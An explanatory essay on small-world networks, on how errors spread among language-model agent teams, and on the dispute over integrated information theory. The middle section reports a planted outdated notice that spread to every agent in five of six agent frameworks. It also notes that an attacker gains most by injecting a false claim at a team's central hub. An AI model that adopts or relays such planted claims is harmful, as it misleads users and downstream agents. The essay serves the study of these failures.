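# Small-world networks, the spread of failures between AI systems, and the dispute over what integrated information measures

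## What is a small-world network, and how few shortcuts does it take to make one?

A small-world network is a sparse network in which most links are local, but a short chain of links joins almost any two nodes. Friendship is the usual example. People mostly know others from the same street or workplace, but some also have a friend or two far away, and those few friendships connect distant circles of friends. The name comes from social psychology. In the late 1960s Stanley Milgram gave letters to people in Nebraska and asked them to get each one to a stockbroker in Boston, passing it only to someone they knew by first name. The letters that arrived had taken about six steps on average. Newman recounts the experiment in *Models of the Small World* (2000) and warns that it left plenty of room for error.

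Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Nature* in 1998. Girvan writes in *How the Small-World Model Transformed How We Think about Connectivity* that many people date the start of network science to the 1998 paper. Researchers have since applied its ideas to epidemics, brains and power grids. More recently, people have used the model to predict how fast errors would spread among AI agents, with each agent as a node. It has also come up in a dispute over Φ, a proposed measure of consciousness, and over whether a power grid could be conscious.

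Short chains would be easy to explain if circles of acquaintance never overlapped. If everyone had 100 acquaintances, four steps would reach 100 million people. But real circles overlap heavily, because two friends of the same person often know each other. Watts and Strogatz wanted a network with both short chains and overlapping circles.

### The 1998 model

The construction starts with n nodes in a ring, each linked to its k nearest neighbours, half on either side, which makes nk/2 links. The first lap goes clockwise round the ring and considers each node's link to the next node along. With probability p, the far end of that link moves to a node picked at random from the whole ring, avoiding duplicates. The second lap does the same with the links to second-nearest neighbours, and later laps continue outwards until every original link has had one chance to move. The number of links never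 changes. With p = 0 the ring stays a regular lattice, and with p = 1 every link moves and the result is close to a random graph.

Two numbers describe what happens in between:

- The characteristic path length, L, is the number of links on the shortest path between two nodes, averaged over all pairs.
- The clustering coefficient, C, measures overlap. A node with m neighbours could have at most m(m−1)/2 links among those neighbours. C is the share of these links that exist, averaged over all nodes.

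Watts and Strogatz required n ≫ k ≫ ln n ≫ 1. The first inequality keeps the network sparse, and k ≫ ln n ensures that a random graph of this size is connected. Under these conditions the lattice has L ≈ n/2k and C ≈ 3/4, while the random graph has L ≈ ln n/ln k and C ≈ k/n. Distances therefore grow in proportion to n on the lattice, but only in proportion to ln n on the random graph.

Their worked case has n = 1,000 and k = 10, which gives 5,000 links. On the lattice n/2k is 50, and an exact formula from Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models* (2000), gives 50.45. The exact lattice clustering is 3(k−2)/4(k−1), or 0.67. For the random graph, ln 1,000/ln 10 gives an L of 3, and k/n gives a C of 0.01. (With ln 1,000 at 6.9, a k of 10 meets the condition only loosely, and simulated random graphs come out at 3.2.)

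The table shows how the same ring changes as p rises. The path lengths are simulation results that Newman reports. The clustering values for p = 1/64 and p = 1/4 come from a formula explained below.

| Rewiring probability p | Links moved, on average | L | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lattice) | 0 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 1/64 | 78 | 7.4 | 0.64 |
| 1/4 | 1,250 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| Random graph | all | 3.2 | 0.01 |

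The network in the row for p = 1/64 is the small world. Its paths are a little over twice as long as a random graph's, and its clustering is nearly as high as the lattice's.

### Why a few shortcuts are enough

Suppose we add a link between two nodes on opposite sides of the ring, which were 100 steps apart. Each end of the link has 101 nodes within ten steps, counting the end itself. Any node in one group can now reach any node in the other in at most 21 steps, down from at least 80, so this one link brings more than 10,000 pairs closer together. Later shortcuts shorten paths less, because they mostly join regions that earlier ones have already brought together.

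Rewiring has no such multiplied effect on clustering, which depends on triangles. A triangle lasts only if all three of its links stay in place, which happens with probability (1−p)³, so C is very nearly its lattice value times (1−p)³, as Barrat and Weigt showed. At p = 0.01, about 50 of the 5,000 links move and C drops by 3%, from 0.67 to 0.65.

Watts and Strogatz called the transition to a small world almost undetectable at the local level. Moving one end of a link changes the links of three nodes: the one at the fixed end, the one that loses a neighbour and the one that gains one. Fifty moves can therefore affect at most 150 of the 1,000 nodes, so at least 850 have exactly the links they started with.

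Newman estimates that about five and a half shortcuts halve L and 56 cut it to a tenth, in a version of the model that adds shortcuts and leaves the original links in place. *Mean-field solution of the small-world network model*, by Newman, Moore and Watts, gives an approximate formula that puts the numbers at 3.5 and 44, though it is less accurate when shortcuts are few. Neither estimate depends on the size of the ring, provided the ring is large. The reduction is smaller on the 1,000-node ring, where moving 78 links cuts L to about a seventh, because each shortcut itself takes a step to cross and L can't fall much further.

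A larger ring needs more shortcuts to become a small world, so six won't always be enough. Barrat and Weigt proved that if the number of moved links is fixed, L still grows in proportion to n. In a ring of a million nodes, distances are enormous even after they are halved. For L to grow only logarithmically, the number of shortcuts has to rise with n, as it does when p is fixed. Barrat and Weigt also found that p has no critical value, since for any p above zero, a large enough ring becomes a small world.

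The placement of shortcuts also affects L. In *Smallest small-world network*, Nishikawa, Motter and colleagues count a link as a shortcut if its two ends would be more than two steps apart without it. They took a ring of 1,000 nodes with two links each, for which L is about 250. Ten random shortcuts reduced L to about 88, while ten shortcuts from one central node to evenly spaced points reduced it to about 45. The second design is fragile, because losing the central node removes all ten shortcuts.

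### Film actors, a power grid and a worm

Watts and Strogatz then measured L and C in three real networks. They chose these networks because complete wiring diagrams existed. In the film network, the nodes are actors, and two actors are linked if they have appeared in a film together. In the power grid of the western United States, the nodes are generators, transformers and substations, and the links are high-voltage lines. In the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the nodes are neurons, and two neurons are linked if a synapse or gap junction connects them.

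| Network | Nodes | Links per node | L | L, random graph | C | C, random graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors | 225,226 | 61 | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Power grid | 4,941 | 2.67 | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| *C. elegans* | 282 | 14 | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

They classed all three as small worlds. The actors and the worm fit well, with paths about a fifth longer than a random graph's. The grid fits less well, because its average path length L is 18.7, about 50% longer than the random graph's 12.4. It also falls outside the model's own condition, since its 2.67 links per node is far below ln 4,941, which is 8.5. The last figure in its row, the random graph's clustering, looks like a misprint. The formula k/n gives 0.0005, as Newman prints, which would make the grid about 150 times as clustered as a random graph.

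Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure of the North American Electric Power Infrastructure*, re-examined the western grid using a more detailed model with 11,432 nodes. They found an average path length L of 26.1, compared with 10.3 for a random graph, and concluded that power grids are not small worlds. One of their tests seems too strict. It requires L to stay below ln n, about 9.3 here, but the Watts–Strogatz network they built for comparison has an L of 22.9 and would also fail. Their better evidence is that L grows faster than ln n across grids of different sizes. The grid is certainly clustered, but the 1998 paper set no limit on how long a small world's paths can be, so whether the grid qualifies depends on the limit one chooses.

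All three measurements also treat every link as two-way and equal, a weakness Watts and Strogatz acknowledged. Most synapses carry signals in one direction, and some power lines carry far more than others. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how much direction matters. It analysed the complete wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which is much larger than the worm's nervous system, with about 128,000 neurons. When direction is ignored, L is 3.91, against 3.57 for a random graph, and C is 0.046, against 0.0003. When paths have to follow the direction of the synapses, the average rises to 4.42 steps, and the share of neurons that can all reach one another falls from 98.8% to 93.3%. The fly's brain has short paths either way, so the worm's nervous system may too, but direction could matter much more in a network with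 fewer return connections.

### A disease on the ring

To find out whether any of this affects behaviour, Watts and Strogatz simulated an epidemic on the rewired rings:

1. One infected individual enters a healthy population.
2. During one unit of time, that individual infects each healthy neighbour with probability r.
3. The individual then recovers with immunity or dies, and in either case can neither catch nor pass on the disease again.
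4. The newly infected do the same, and so on until the disease has reached everyone or died out.

They first asked how infectious a disease must be to reach half the population. The required infectiousness, r, falls quickly as p rises from zero, so a disease that would die out on the lattice can become an epidemic after a little rewiring. This is probably because an infected node's neighbours on a lattice mostly share the same neighbours, so many of their contacts are with nodes that have already had the disease, while a shortcut leads to a region where no node has had it.

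Next they set r = 1, so that every contact infects, and timed how long the disease took to reach everyone. The curve of this time against p has almost the same shape as the curve of L, because a disease that always infects moves along every path at once, one link per time step, and so reaches each node by the shortest route. On the unrewired ring of 1,000 nodes, it infects ten new nodes per step and needs 100 steps to reach the far side. When it crosses a shortcut, it starts a second outbreak that spreads in both directions and reaches other shortcuts. With only a few per cent of links moved, the time to infect everyone is nearly as short as on a random graph. Watts and Strogatz were alarmed by how few shortcuts this took. They pointed out that people know when they take on more partners but can't tell when shortcuts have shortened the paths between them and everyone else.

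The result applies to other kinds of spread only if one contact is also enough to pass on whatever is spreading. Newman notes that other processes were studied on the same rings, where coupled oscillators synchronized more easily on a small-world network than on a lattice, but cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma arose less often.

### Efficient networks that are not small worlds

L has an awkward property: if a single node loses all its links, its distance to the others is infinite, and so is the average. Latora and Marchiori, in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks* (2001), avoided this by averaging the reciprocals of the distances. Their global efficiency is

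E = [1/(n(n−1))] × Σ 1/d(i,j),

where d(i,j) is the shortest-path distance from node i to node j and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different nodes. A pair with no path between them adds zero. When all links have equal length, E is 1 for a network in which every node links to every other.

A ring of six nodes has 15 pairs of nodes: six at distance 1, six at distance 2 and three at distance 3. The reciprocals of these distances add up to 6 + 3 + 1 = 10, so the efficiency E is 10/15, or 0.667. Adding a link between two opposite nodes cuts their distance from 3 to 1 and changes no other distance. The sum becomes 7 + 3 + 2/3, and E rises to 0.711. Neither network contains a triangle, so the clustering coefficient C stays at zero, and the added link makes the network more efficient without bringing it closer to a small world.

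The same holds at larger scale. Latora and Marchiori rewired a ring with n = 1,000 and k = 20 and found that global efficiency was highest, at 0.4, in the random graph. They also measured local efficiency, which plays much the same role as C. It is the efficiency of the network formed by a node's neighbours after the node is removed, averaged over all nodes. Local efficiency was 0.82 on the lattice and close to zero on the random graph. At p = 0.1, global efficiency was already near 0.4 and local efficiency had dropped only a little. They therefore defined a small world as a network with high global and local efficiency. The wiring between areas of a cat's cortex qualifies, with a global efficiency of 0.69 and a local efficiency of 0.83, although a random graph of the same size has a slightly higher global efficiency of 0.70.

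Boston's subway on its own is not a small-world network. Measured by geographical distance, its global efficiency is 0.63, but its local efficiency is only 0.03, because closing one station cuts the line between the stations on either side. Adding the city's buses raises the figures to 0.72 and 0.46, and Latora and Marchiori count the combined system as a small world.

Global efficiency is also calculated as if traffic always takes the shortest path. An epidemic finds that path automatically because it spreads along every path at once. Newman describes Jon Kleinberg's proof that no method reliably finds the short paths in a Watts–Strogatz network for a single message when each node forwards it knowing only its own surroundings. Kleinberg also showed that a simple local rule finds short routes if shortcuts become rarer with length at one particular rate, and that the search is much harder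 at any other rate.

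## Do shortcuts make failures spread faster between AI systems?

The prediction that shortcuts make failures spread faster between AI systems is based on a 1998 epidemic model, with AI agents in place of people. If one message is enough to pass on an error, a few shortcuts should spread it quickly across a large network. But agents often accept a claim only after several others have repeated it. In the most direct test so far, which moved links between language-model agents without adding any, claims spread further on a ring, which has no shortcuts, than on a random graph.

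In this research, a node is an agent, usually a copy of a language model with its own instructions. A link runs from agent j to agent i if j's output becomes part of i's input text, and these links form the communication graph. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call an agent infected if it adopts a false claim, meaning that its output implies the claim or depends on it. Suppose a planning agent wrongly writes that a program needs version 2 of a software library. A coding agent that then writes code for version 2 is infected, even if it never mentions the version. An agent that quotes the claim to reject it is not infected.

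### When an error grows

In Xie and colleagues' model, s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t. Each agent holding the claim gets one chance per round to infect each agent that reads its output, and succeeds with probability β. It also drops the claim with probability δ, through self-correction or outside checks. This gives

s_i(t+1) = (1−δ) s_i(t) + (1−s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − β s_j(t))],

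where the product runs over every agent j whose output i reads. The square bracket is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. While few agents hold the claim, the bracket is close to β times the sum of the s_j(t), and the model becomes linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1−δ)I + βA] s(t).

Here s(t) is the list of all the probabilities, I is the identity matrix, and A is the link matrix, which has a 1 in row i and column j if i reads j, and a 0 otherwise. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute eigenvalue of A. A small outbreak ends up multiplying by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it grows if

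βρ(A) > δ.

Shortcuts barely affect this condition. On a ring where every agent has k neighbours, every row of A adds up to k, so its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), is k. Rewiring doesn't change the number of links, so agents still have k links on average. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) note in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that ρ(A) can't fall below this average when links run both ways. It can rise a little, because rewiring leaves some agents with more links than others. For 1,000 agents that start with ten links each, ρ(A) is about 10.5 by a standard estimate (the mean squared number of links divided by the mean), even after every link has moved.

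The threshold also seems easy to pass. Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four arrangements of agents and found β between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ between 0 and 0.025. Even with the lowest β and the highest δ, ρ(A) only has to exceed 0.07, and two agents that read each other have a ρ(A) of 1. The researchers also tested six popular frameworks for building agent teams by planting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, even in some teams with an agent assigned to review the work.

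If shortcuts make failures worse, they must therefore do so by increasing speed and reach, which the linear model predicts badly. Suppose every message infects its recipient and no agent drops the claim. On a ring with k = 10, the linear model predicts that the number of infected agents will grow 11-fold each round, from 1 to 11 and then 121. The true numbers are 1, 11 and 21, because most second-round messages go to agents that already hold the claim. On a random graph with as many links, about 100 agents hold it after two rounds, because the newly infected agents share few neighbours.

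If δ is zero, the claim eventually reaches every agent that has a path from the source, whatever the rewiring probability p, and shortcuts affect only how soon this happens. If agents correct themselves or stop passing the claim on, shortcuts can also affect how many agents it reaches.

### Adding links and moving them

Niu and colleagues connected six agents running grok-4.3, a model from xAI, first in a ring with two links per agent, then with four links per agent, and finally with every agent linked to every other. For each of 36 invented questions, one agent started with a false answer and sent it to its neighbours. The experiment does not test shortcuts, although it resembles a test of them. The path lengths and clustering in the table follow from the shapes of the three graphs.

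| Links per agent | Total links | L | C | Neighbours infected in the first round | Share of exposed neighbours infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.333 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1.667 | 0.333 |

The number of infections rose in exact proportion to the number of neighbours because of the instructions the agents were given. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability, and the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80. Two of the six private sources were rated below 0.80, and the agents followed the ratings in all 420 decisions, so on average a third of those exposed accepted the false answer. Niu and colleagues describe this as a test of instruction-following.

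The experiment shows that an error infects more agents when its source sends it to more agents. It can't isolate the effect of shortcuts, because the number of links, the average path length (L) and the clustering coefficient (C) all changed at once. A test of shortcuts would move links while keeping their number fixed.

Even the effect of adding links depends on every link carrying a full-strength message. If each agent instead has a fixed message budget, an agent with ten recipients gives each a tenth of its output. Niu and colleagues prove that an infected agent then infects qb others on average in the early stage, where b is its total budget of exposure and q is the chance that exposure leads to adoption. This holds for any communication graph in which every agent has at least one recipient and all agents are equally susceptible. Dividing the weight of each agent's links by the number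 of links makes every column of the link matrix add up to 1. This fixes the matrix's spectral radius at 1, so neither adding nor moving links affects the threshold.

Outbreaks can still vary in size. In simulations of 32 agents with fixed budgets, the chance that a claim infected at least seven of them ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of links, even though the threshold model gave the same growth factor in every case.

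### When one message is not enough

All these models assume simple contagion, in which a single contact can pass something on. In complex contagion, an individual needs reinforcement from several neighbours. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) credits the distinction to Damon Centola and Michael Macy's 2007 paper *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*.

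In a simple model, agents form a ring. Each has four neighbours, two on either side, and adopts a claim once two of them repeat it. If agents 1 and 2 hold the claim, agent 3 adopts it from them. Agent 4 then adopts it from agents 2 and 3, and the claim moves round the ring. Adding a shortcut from agent 2 to agent 500 doesn't make the claim jump, because agent 500 receives it from only one neighbour. The claim can jump only if two shortcuts from agents that hold it end at the same distant agent.

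Rewiring can even stop the spread. If the link between agents 1 and 3 moves elsewhere, agents 3 and 4 each receive the claim only from agent 2, and the claim gets no further in that direction.

Banerjee and Moghaddas tested this with 30 agents on Watts–Strogatz networks, keeping the average number of links fixed and changing only p. The claims were forecasts of the next day's temperature in Boston. They first measured how likely an agent was to accept a forecast depending on how many of its ten peers had accepted it. The likelihood followed an S-shaped curve, staying low when few peers had accepted the forecast and then rising steeply as more did. They then compared the ring with a random graph, using claims plausible enough that the outcome could go either way.

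| Model and claim | Final share of believers, ring (p = 0) | Final share of believers, random graph (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commute time | 62% | 48% |

In all three versions the claim reached more agents on the ring than on the random graph, contrary to what the 1998 epidemic would suggest. But the networks were small, and their clustering of 0.60 and 0.20 corresponds to about six links per agent. The average path was therefore only about three steps on the ring and two on the random graph, so shortcuts could shorten it very little. The comparison also left out the range between p = 0 and p = 1 where small worlds lie, and it measured final reach instead of speed. No published experiment appears to time the spread of an error between language-model agents as p changes and the number of links stays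 fixed.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) offers some indirect support for the importance of local reinforcement. It describes populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents choosing between two words. With the pair "young" and "old", the agents could reach consensus only on networks where they had similar numbers of links. When the researchers kept each agent's number of links but no longer gave it lasting neighbours, consensus never formed.

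Whether an agent needs reinforcement from several peers before accepting a claim depends on its instructions and on the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents told to be credulous accepted a forecast from a single peer, while agents told to be sceptical never accepted it. A plausible forecast needed support from three expert peers, or more than nine unreliable ones, to be accepted.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share political posts. Even with the same model and instructions, the probability of sharing varied widely between posts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post supporting gun rights, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, the probability was at most 0.23. A single shortcut could therefore spread the gun-rights post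 much more easily than the others.

The number of contacts matters too, even when the same fraction of them has shared a post. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but when 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. More links didn't always help a post spread. The gun-rights post needed about 3% of agents as initial sharers to reach half the network when agents had two links on average, and about 6% when they had five. This is probably because a single sharer influences an agent more when the agent has few contacts.

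Behavior may spread among language models more like a simple contagion than it does among people. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (2025) reports that language models supported a new policy or adopted a new technology after a smaller fraction of others had done so than human subjects required.

### Shortcuts can also carry corrections

A shortcut that spreads an error can also carry the information an agent needs to correct it. *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks* (2025) models this with equations instead of language models. On Watts–Strogatz networks of 5,000 nodes, misinformation was lowest at an intermediate rewiring probability p, where nodes kept coherent neighbourhoods and a few shortcuts helped distant regions coordinate.

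In *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried small-world wiring in debates among eight agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered questions, read some of the others' answers and revised their own. Random wiring was the most accurate and used the least text. Small-world wiring was nearly as accurate, and its agents moved towards agreement more steadily on school mathematics problems.

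Wang and colleagues suggest that shortcuts stop errors from building up, but they didn't introduce an error and track its spread. Their random network also re-drew all its links every round, so it differed from the small-world network in more than the rewiring probability, p. Eight agents also fall well outside the 1998 model's conditions. The number of links per node, k, should be far larger than ln n, where n is the number of nodes, but in a simple ring of eight both k and ln n are about 2. Such a ring has no triangles, so there is no clustering for rewiring to preserve, and its average path is already only 2.3 steps.

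### How much the wiring explains

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far a push towards or away from a value, such as national security, shifted the final answers of small agent networks. They compared the shifts with a formula that multiplies the agents' susceptibility by the share of output agents the push could reach, then divides by one plus the number of links into the agent where the push started. The formula explained 12% of the variance across 144 combinations of value, network and starting position.

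The other 88% can't all be attributed to the agents, because the formula already includes their susceptibility and may describe the wiring badly. In star-shaped networks, its predictions were negatively correlated with the results.

Other measurements in *ValueFlow* show more directly that the agents matter. Average susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. With the network and model fixed, shifts in the most susceptible value persisted from layer to layer, while shifts in the least susceptible one soon faded.

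Researchers can predict more from a network's wiring once they have measured how its agents respond. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated how each agent in a team changes the errors it receives, and combined these estimates along the team's links. They used the result to predict how strongly errors would affect the final output. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the output directly. Baumann and Starnini likewise predicted the spread of posts well by combining a network's structure with agents' measured responses. Neither study used small-world networks, but the same method could show when shortcuts affect the spread of failures.

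### Are real agent networks small worlds?

The best evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) counts two agents as linked when one replies to the other, and reports an average path length of 2.91 and a clustering coefficient of 0.47. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports more clustering on Moltbook than in nearly all the human networks used for comparison, and more than the uneven number of links per agent can explain.

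*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a longer average path, 3.44, and a much lower clustering coefficient, 0.109. The reported density and average of 4.2 links per agent imply about 380 agents, if links run both ways. A random graph of that size and density would have an average path of about 4.2 and a clustering coefficient of 0.011. Moltbook's clustering is therefore still high for such a sparse network, and on these figures it too looks like a small world, although its paths are shorter than a random graph's.

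Those short paths may result more from a few very well-connected agents than from random shortcuts. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset covering 11,874 Moltbook agents over 30 days, ranks agents by how often they lie on the shortest paths between others. The top 1% of agents account for 46% of the total for this measure.

These graphs also give only a rough idea of how a claim would travel. The path length of 2.91 is calculated as if replies were two-way links, but when one agent replies to another, there is only about a 20% chance that the other has ever replied back. Agents can also read posts without replying. None of the Moltbook measurements tracks whether false claims take the short paths.

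Outside Moltbook the evidence is thinner. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) examines 626 autonomous agents on the Pilot Protocol network. Their clustering coefficient is 0.373, about 47 times that of a random graph, but 34% of the agents have no path to the main group, so at most the main group of 412 agents is a small world. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) let language models choose which links to rewire in simulated networks of 10 to 100 agents. Path length grew with the logarithm of the number of agents, as in a small world, and clustering was higher than in Watts–Strogatz networks with the same rewiring probability p.

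If hubs carry most of the traffic, where an error starts may matter more than how many shortcuts the network has. Xie and colleagues planted an error in two star-shaped teams, where every message passes through a central agent. The error infected every agent in both teams when it started at the centre, but only 10% of agents in one team and 16% in the other when it started at an outer agent. The starting point also matters for deliberate attacks, since an adversary may be able to choose where a false claim enters.

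## Does Φ measure consciousness, or how well a network is connected?

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system affect one another, not on the system's intelligence or behaviour. Its central measure, Φ (phi), is supposed to give the amount of consciousness. Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf think that Φ instead measures how effectively changes travel across a varied network, and that Tononi has mistaken this for consciousness. Neither side has shown that it is right. Φ depends on more than short paths, but the evidence that ties it to consciousness also fits other explanations.

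### From experience to Φ

IIT starts from properties that every conceivable experience is meant to have. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) list five, besides the fact that experience exists. They call these properties axioms and turn each into a postulate, which is a requirement on the physical system that supports the experience.

| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the physical system... |
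|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | exists for whoever has it | must affect itself, and not only things outside it |
| Information | is this specific one | must, in its current state, pick out a specific cause and effect |
| Integration | is one whole | must have causal power that does not reduce to that of separate parts |
| Exclusion | has definite limits | must be one definite set of units, with none added or left out |
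| Composition | has structure, such as a book in a hand | must contain subsets with causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

The theory uses "physical" in a narrow sense, to mean able to affect something and be affected by something. An investigator tests this by putting the system's units into each possible state and recording what happens next. The results form a table of the probability of each next state given each present state, and all the theory's quantities come from that table.

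Two units, A and B, are each either on or off, and each copies the other's state at every step. An investigator starts the pair in each of its four possible states, treating them as equally likely. The present state always determines the next one, so it carries two bits of information about the next state. The investigator then cuts the connection from A to B and feeds B random input instead. A still copies B, but B's next state is now random, so only one bit remains. Cutting the connection from B to A instead also loses one bit, so the pair is integrated.

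If each unit copied only itself, the system's present state would still determine its next one, but separating the units would change nothing, so Φ would be zero. Φ is also zero when A affects B but B never affects A, because blocking B's influence on A changes nothing. A system therefore needs feedback to score above zero, however much information passes through it.

The full calculation also considers what the present state implies about the previous one. It compares many ways of dividing the system and uses the division that does the least damage, after adjusting for how many connections each one cuts. Tononi and Boly choose this division because a system can't be more integrated than it is across its weakest link. The result is the system's integrated information, written φs. Among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the highest φs supports consciousness, and Tononi and Boly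 call that set a complex.

The last step is to calculate Φ, the sum of the integrated information of all the complex's "distinctions" (the causes and effects that its subsets specify) and "relations" (the overlaps among them). A complex of n on-off units can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ−1) − 1 relations. For three units, the limits are 7 distinctions and 127 relations; for ten, they are 1,023 distinctions and a 308-digit number of relations. Earlier versions of the theory used Φ both to choose the complex and to measure its consciousness, so people on both sides of the dispute often write Φ where Tononi and Boly now write φs.

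### The argument from power grids

Merker, Williford and Rudrauf published their criticism in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints a target article together with commentaries and a response. The article, *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (2021), drew 23 commentaries. Its argument has four steps:

1. IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information. If the two are the same thing, every system with enough integrated information is conscious, whatever it is made of.
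2. The formal properties of Φ show that it measures "the causal efficacy with which differentiated networks accomplish global information transfer". A differentiated network is one that can be in many distinct states, and transfer is global when a change in one place can affect the rest.
3. Large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some electronic circuit boards and social networks also fit this description.
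4. Either all these systems are conscious, or Φ measures something other than consciousness. Merker and his co-authors conclude that it measures something else.

The article's abstract does not mention small-world networks, and the argument doesn't need them, because a network can spread changes efficiently without the clustering that a small world requires. The connection comes from the critics' sources. *The integrated information theory of consciousness* (Merker, Williford and Rudrauf, 2022), their response under the same main title, cites Milgram's paper on the small-world problem and a survey of complex networks co-written by Vito Latora, one of the two researchers who defined global efficiency.

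Step 4 will persuade only people who find a conscious power grid absurd, and some of IIT's supporters accept that consciousness is common in nature. Christof Koch, one of its best-known advocates, subtitled a 2019 book *Why Consciousness Is Widespread but Can't Be Computed*. Critics think this takes IIT towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature, and away from science. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, agree that the theory implies that space is full of conscious or nearly conscious systems, but they don't see this as a problem for the theory.

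The argument is stronger if the critics can explain why the human cortex would have this organisation for some other reason. They propose that it serves memory consolidation, the process that makes recent memories last. Consolidation might need this organisation because a single memory can involve many areas of the cortex. The memory of a dinner, for example, includes faces, voices, tastes and a room, which different areas handle, so storing it as one memory takes both specialised areas and good connections between them. A cortex built for this would have high integrated information whether or not integrated information is consciousness.

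Finding a function for the organisation doesn't refute IIT, though. Tononi and Boly separate what a system is from what it does, and the same wiring could consolidate memories and also be conscious. The memory proposal shows only that the cortex's wiring is not, by itself, evidence for the theory.

### Is anything transferred?

Tononi's group objected in a commentary that Φ does not measure transfer, because the theory does not involve anything moving from place to place. Tononi and Boly make a similar distinction between information as a message passed from a sender to a receiver and information as the causal structure a system has for itself. Merker and colleagues replied that by "transfer" they had meant only causal change, in which one unit's state alters another's.

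That clarification removes much of the disagreement. In the two-unit example, cutting the connection from A to B matters because A's state would otherwise have changed B's. The remaining difference is that Φ depends on what would happen from every possible state, so a network can have a high Φ even when every unit is off and an engineer would measure no traffic.

Φ also differs from efficiency, which is high when the paths between units are short. Suppose a single link joins two groups of 50 units, and every unit is linked to all the others in its group. The network's global efficiency, the average of one divided by the distance between each pair of units, is 0.67, almost as high as the 0.69 that Latora and Marchiori found for the cat's cortex. But cutting the link between the groups separates them completely, so the whole is only weakly integrated, and each group alone would probably have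 a higher φs than the whole.

Tononi and Boly expect this. They write that modules create "fault lines" along which a large system breaks into smaller complexes, and that a dense lattice holds together better. As far as wiring is concerned, then, Φ should depend on how hard the network is to divide as well as on how quickly a change crosses it. Some of the commentators summarised the critics' view as "network efficiency", which leaves out the difficulty of dividing the network. The critics' own phrase about causal efficacy in differentiated networks comes closer, since it doesn't refer to path length.

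### Societies, grids and a photodiode

Tononi's group also replied that the critics had left out most of the theory. A conscious system has to satisfy all five postulates, and differentiation and integration satisfy only some of them. The exclusion postulate matters most here, because it allows only the set of units with the maximum Φ to be conscious.

Integrated information theory holds that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest φs is conscious. Any social network of people overlaps with its members' brains, and the causal links within a brain are presumably much tighter than those between brains, so the network isn't conscious. Strangely, the same rule implies that if technology ever joined several brains so closely that the group had a higher φs than any of its members, the members would stop being conscious as individuals.

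Exclusion also has weaker support than the other postulates. Barrett and colleagues note that the axiom behind it, unlike the others, isn't obvious from introspection, although they consider it a reasonable assumption. By introspection, people can confirm that their visual field has an edge, but they can't rule out a larger or smaller experience in the same brain at the same time.

Power grids are harder to exclude because they contain no brains, whose φs would exceed the grid's. A grid would still be excluded if one of its parts, such as a control circuit, had a higher φs than the whole. But the control circuit would then be slightly conscious, and anyone who finds a conscious grid absurd would probably object to that too. Tononi and Boly accept that very small complexes are everywhere, but they call them "ontological dust" and say these would not be conscious in any meaningful way.

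Tononi's group argued that computers and the internet have only trivial Φ. In IIT, Φ depends on the causal structure of the hardware, whatever program it runs. Tononi and Boly write that the postulates can prove that a present-day computer wouldn't share our experience even if it did everything we do. Merker and colleagues replied that the theory's defenders would have to estimate Φ for a power grid before denying that it is conscious.

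This is a fair demand, but it applies to the critics too. They say that IIT requires conscious power grids, and they can't know that without an estimate either. Nobody has one. According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has computed Φ for any real physical system, and it isn't even well defined for one. The answer depends on three choices:

- **The units.** An investigator could treat a grid as a set of substations, or of transistors, or of atoms.
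- **The time step.** The states under comparison could be a millisecond apart, or an hour.
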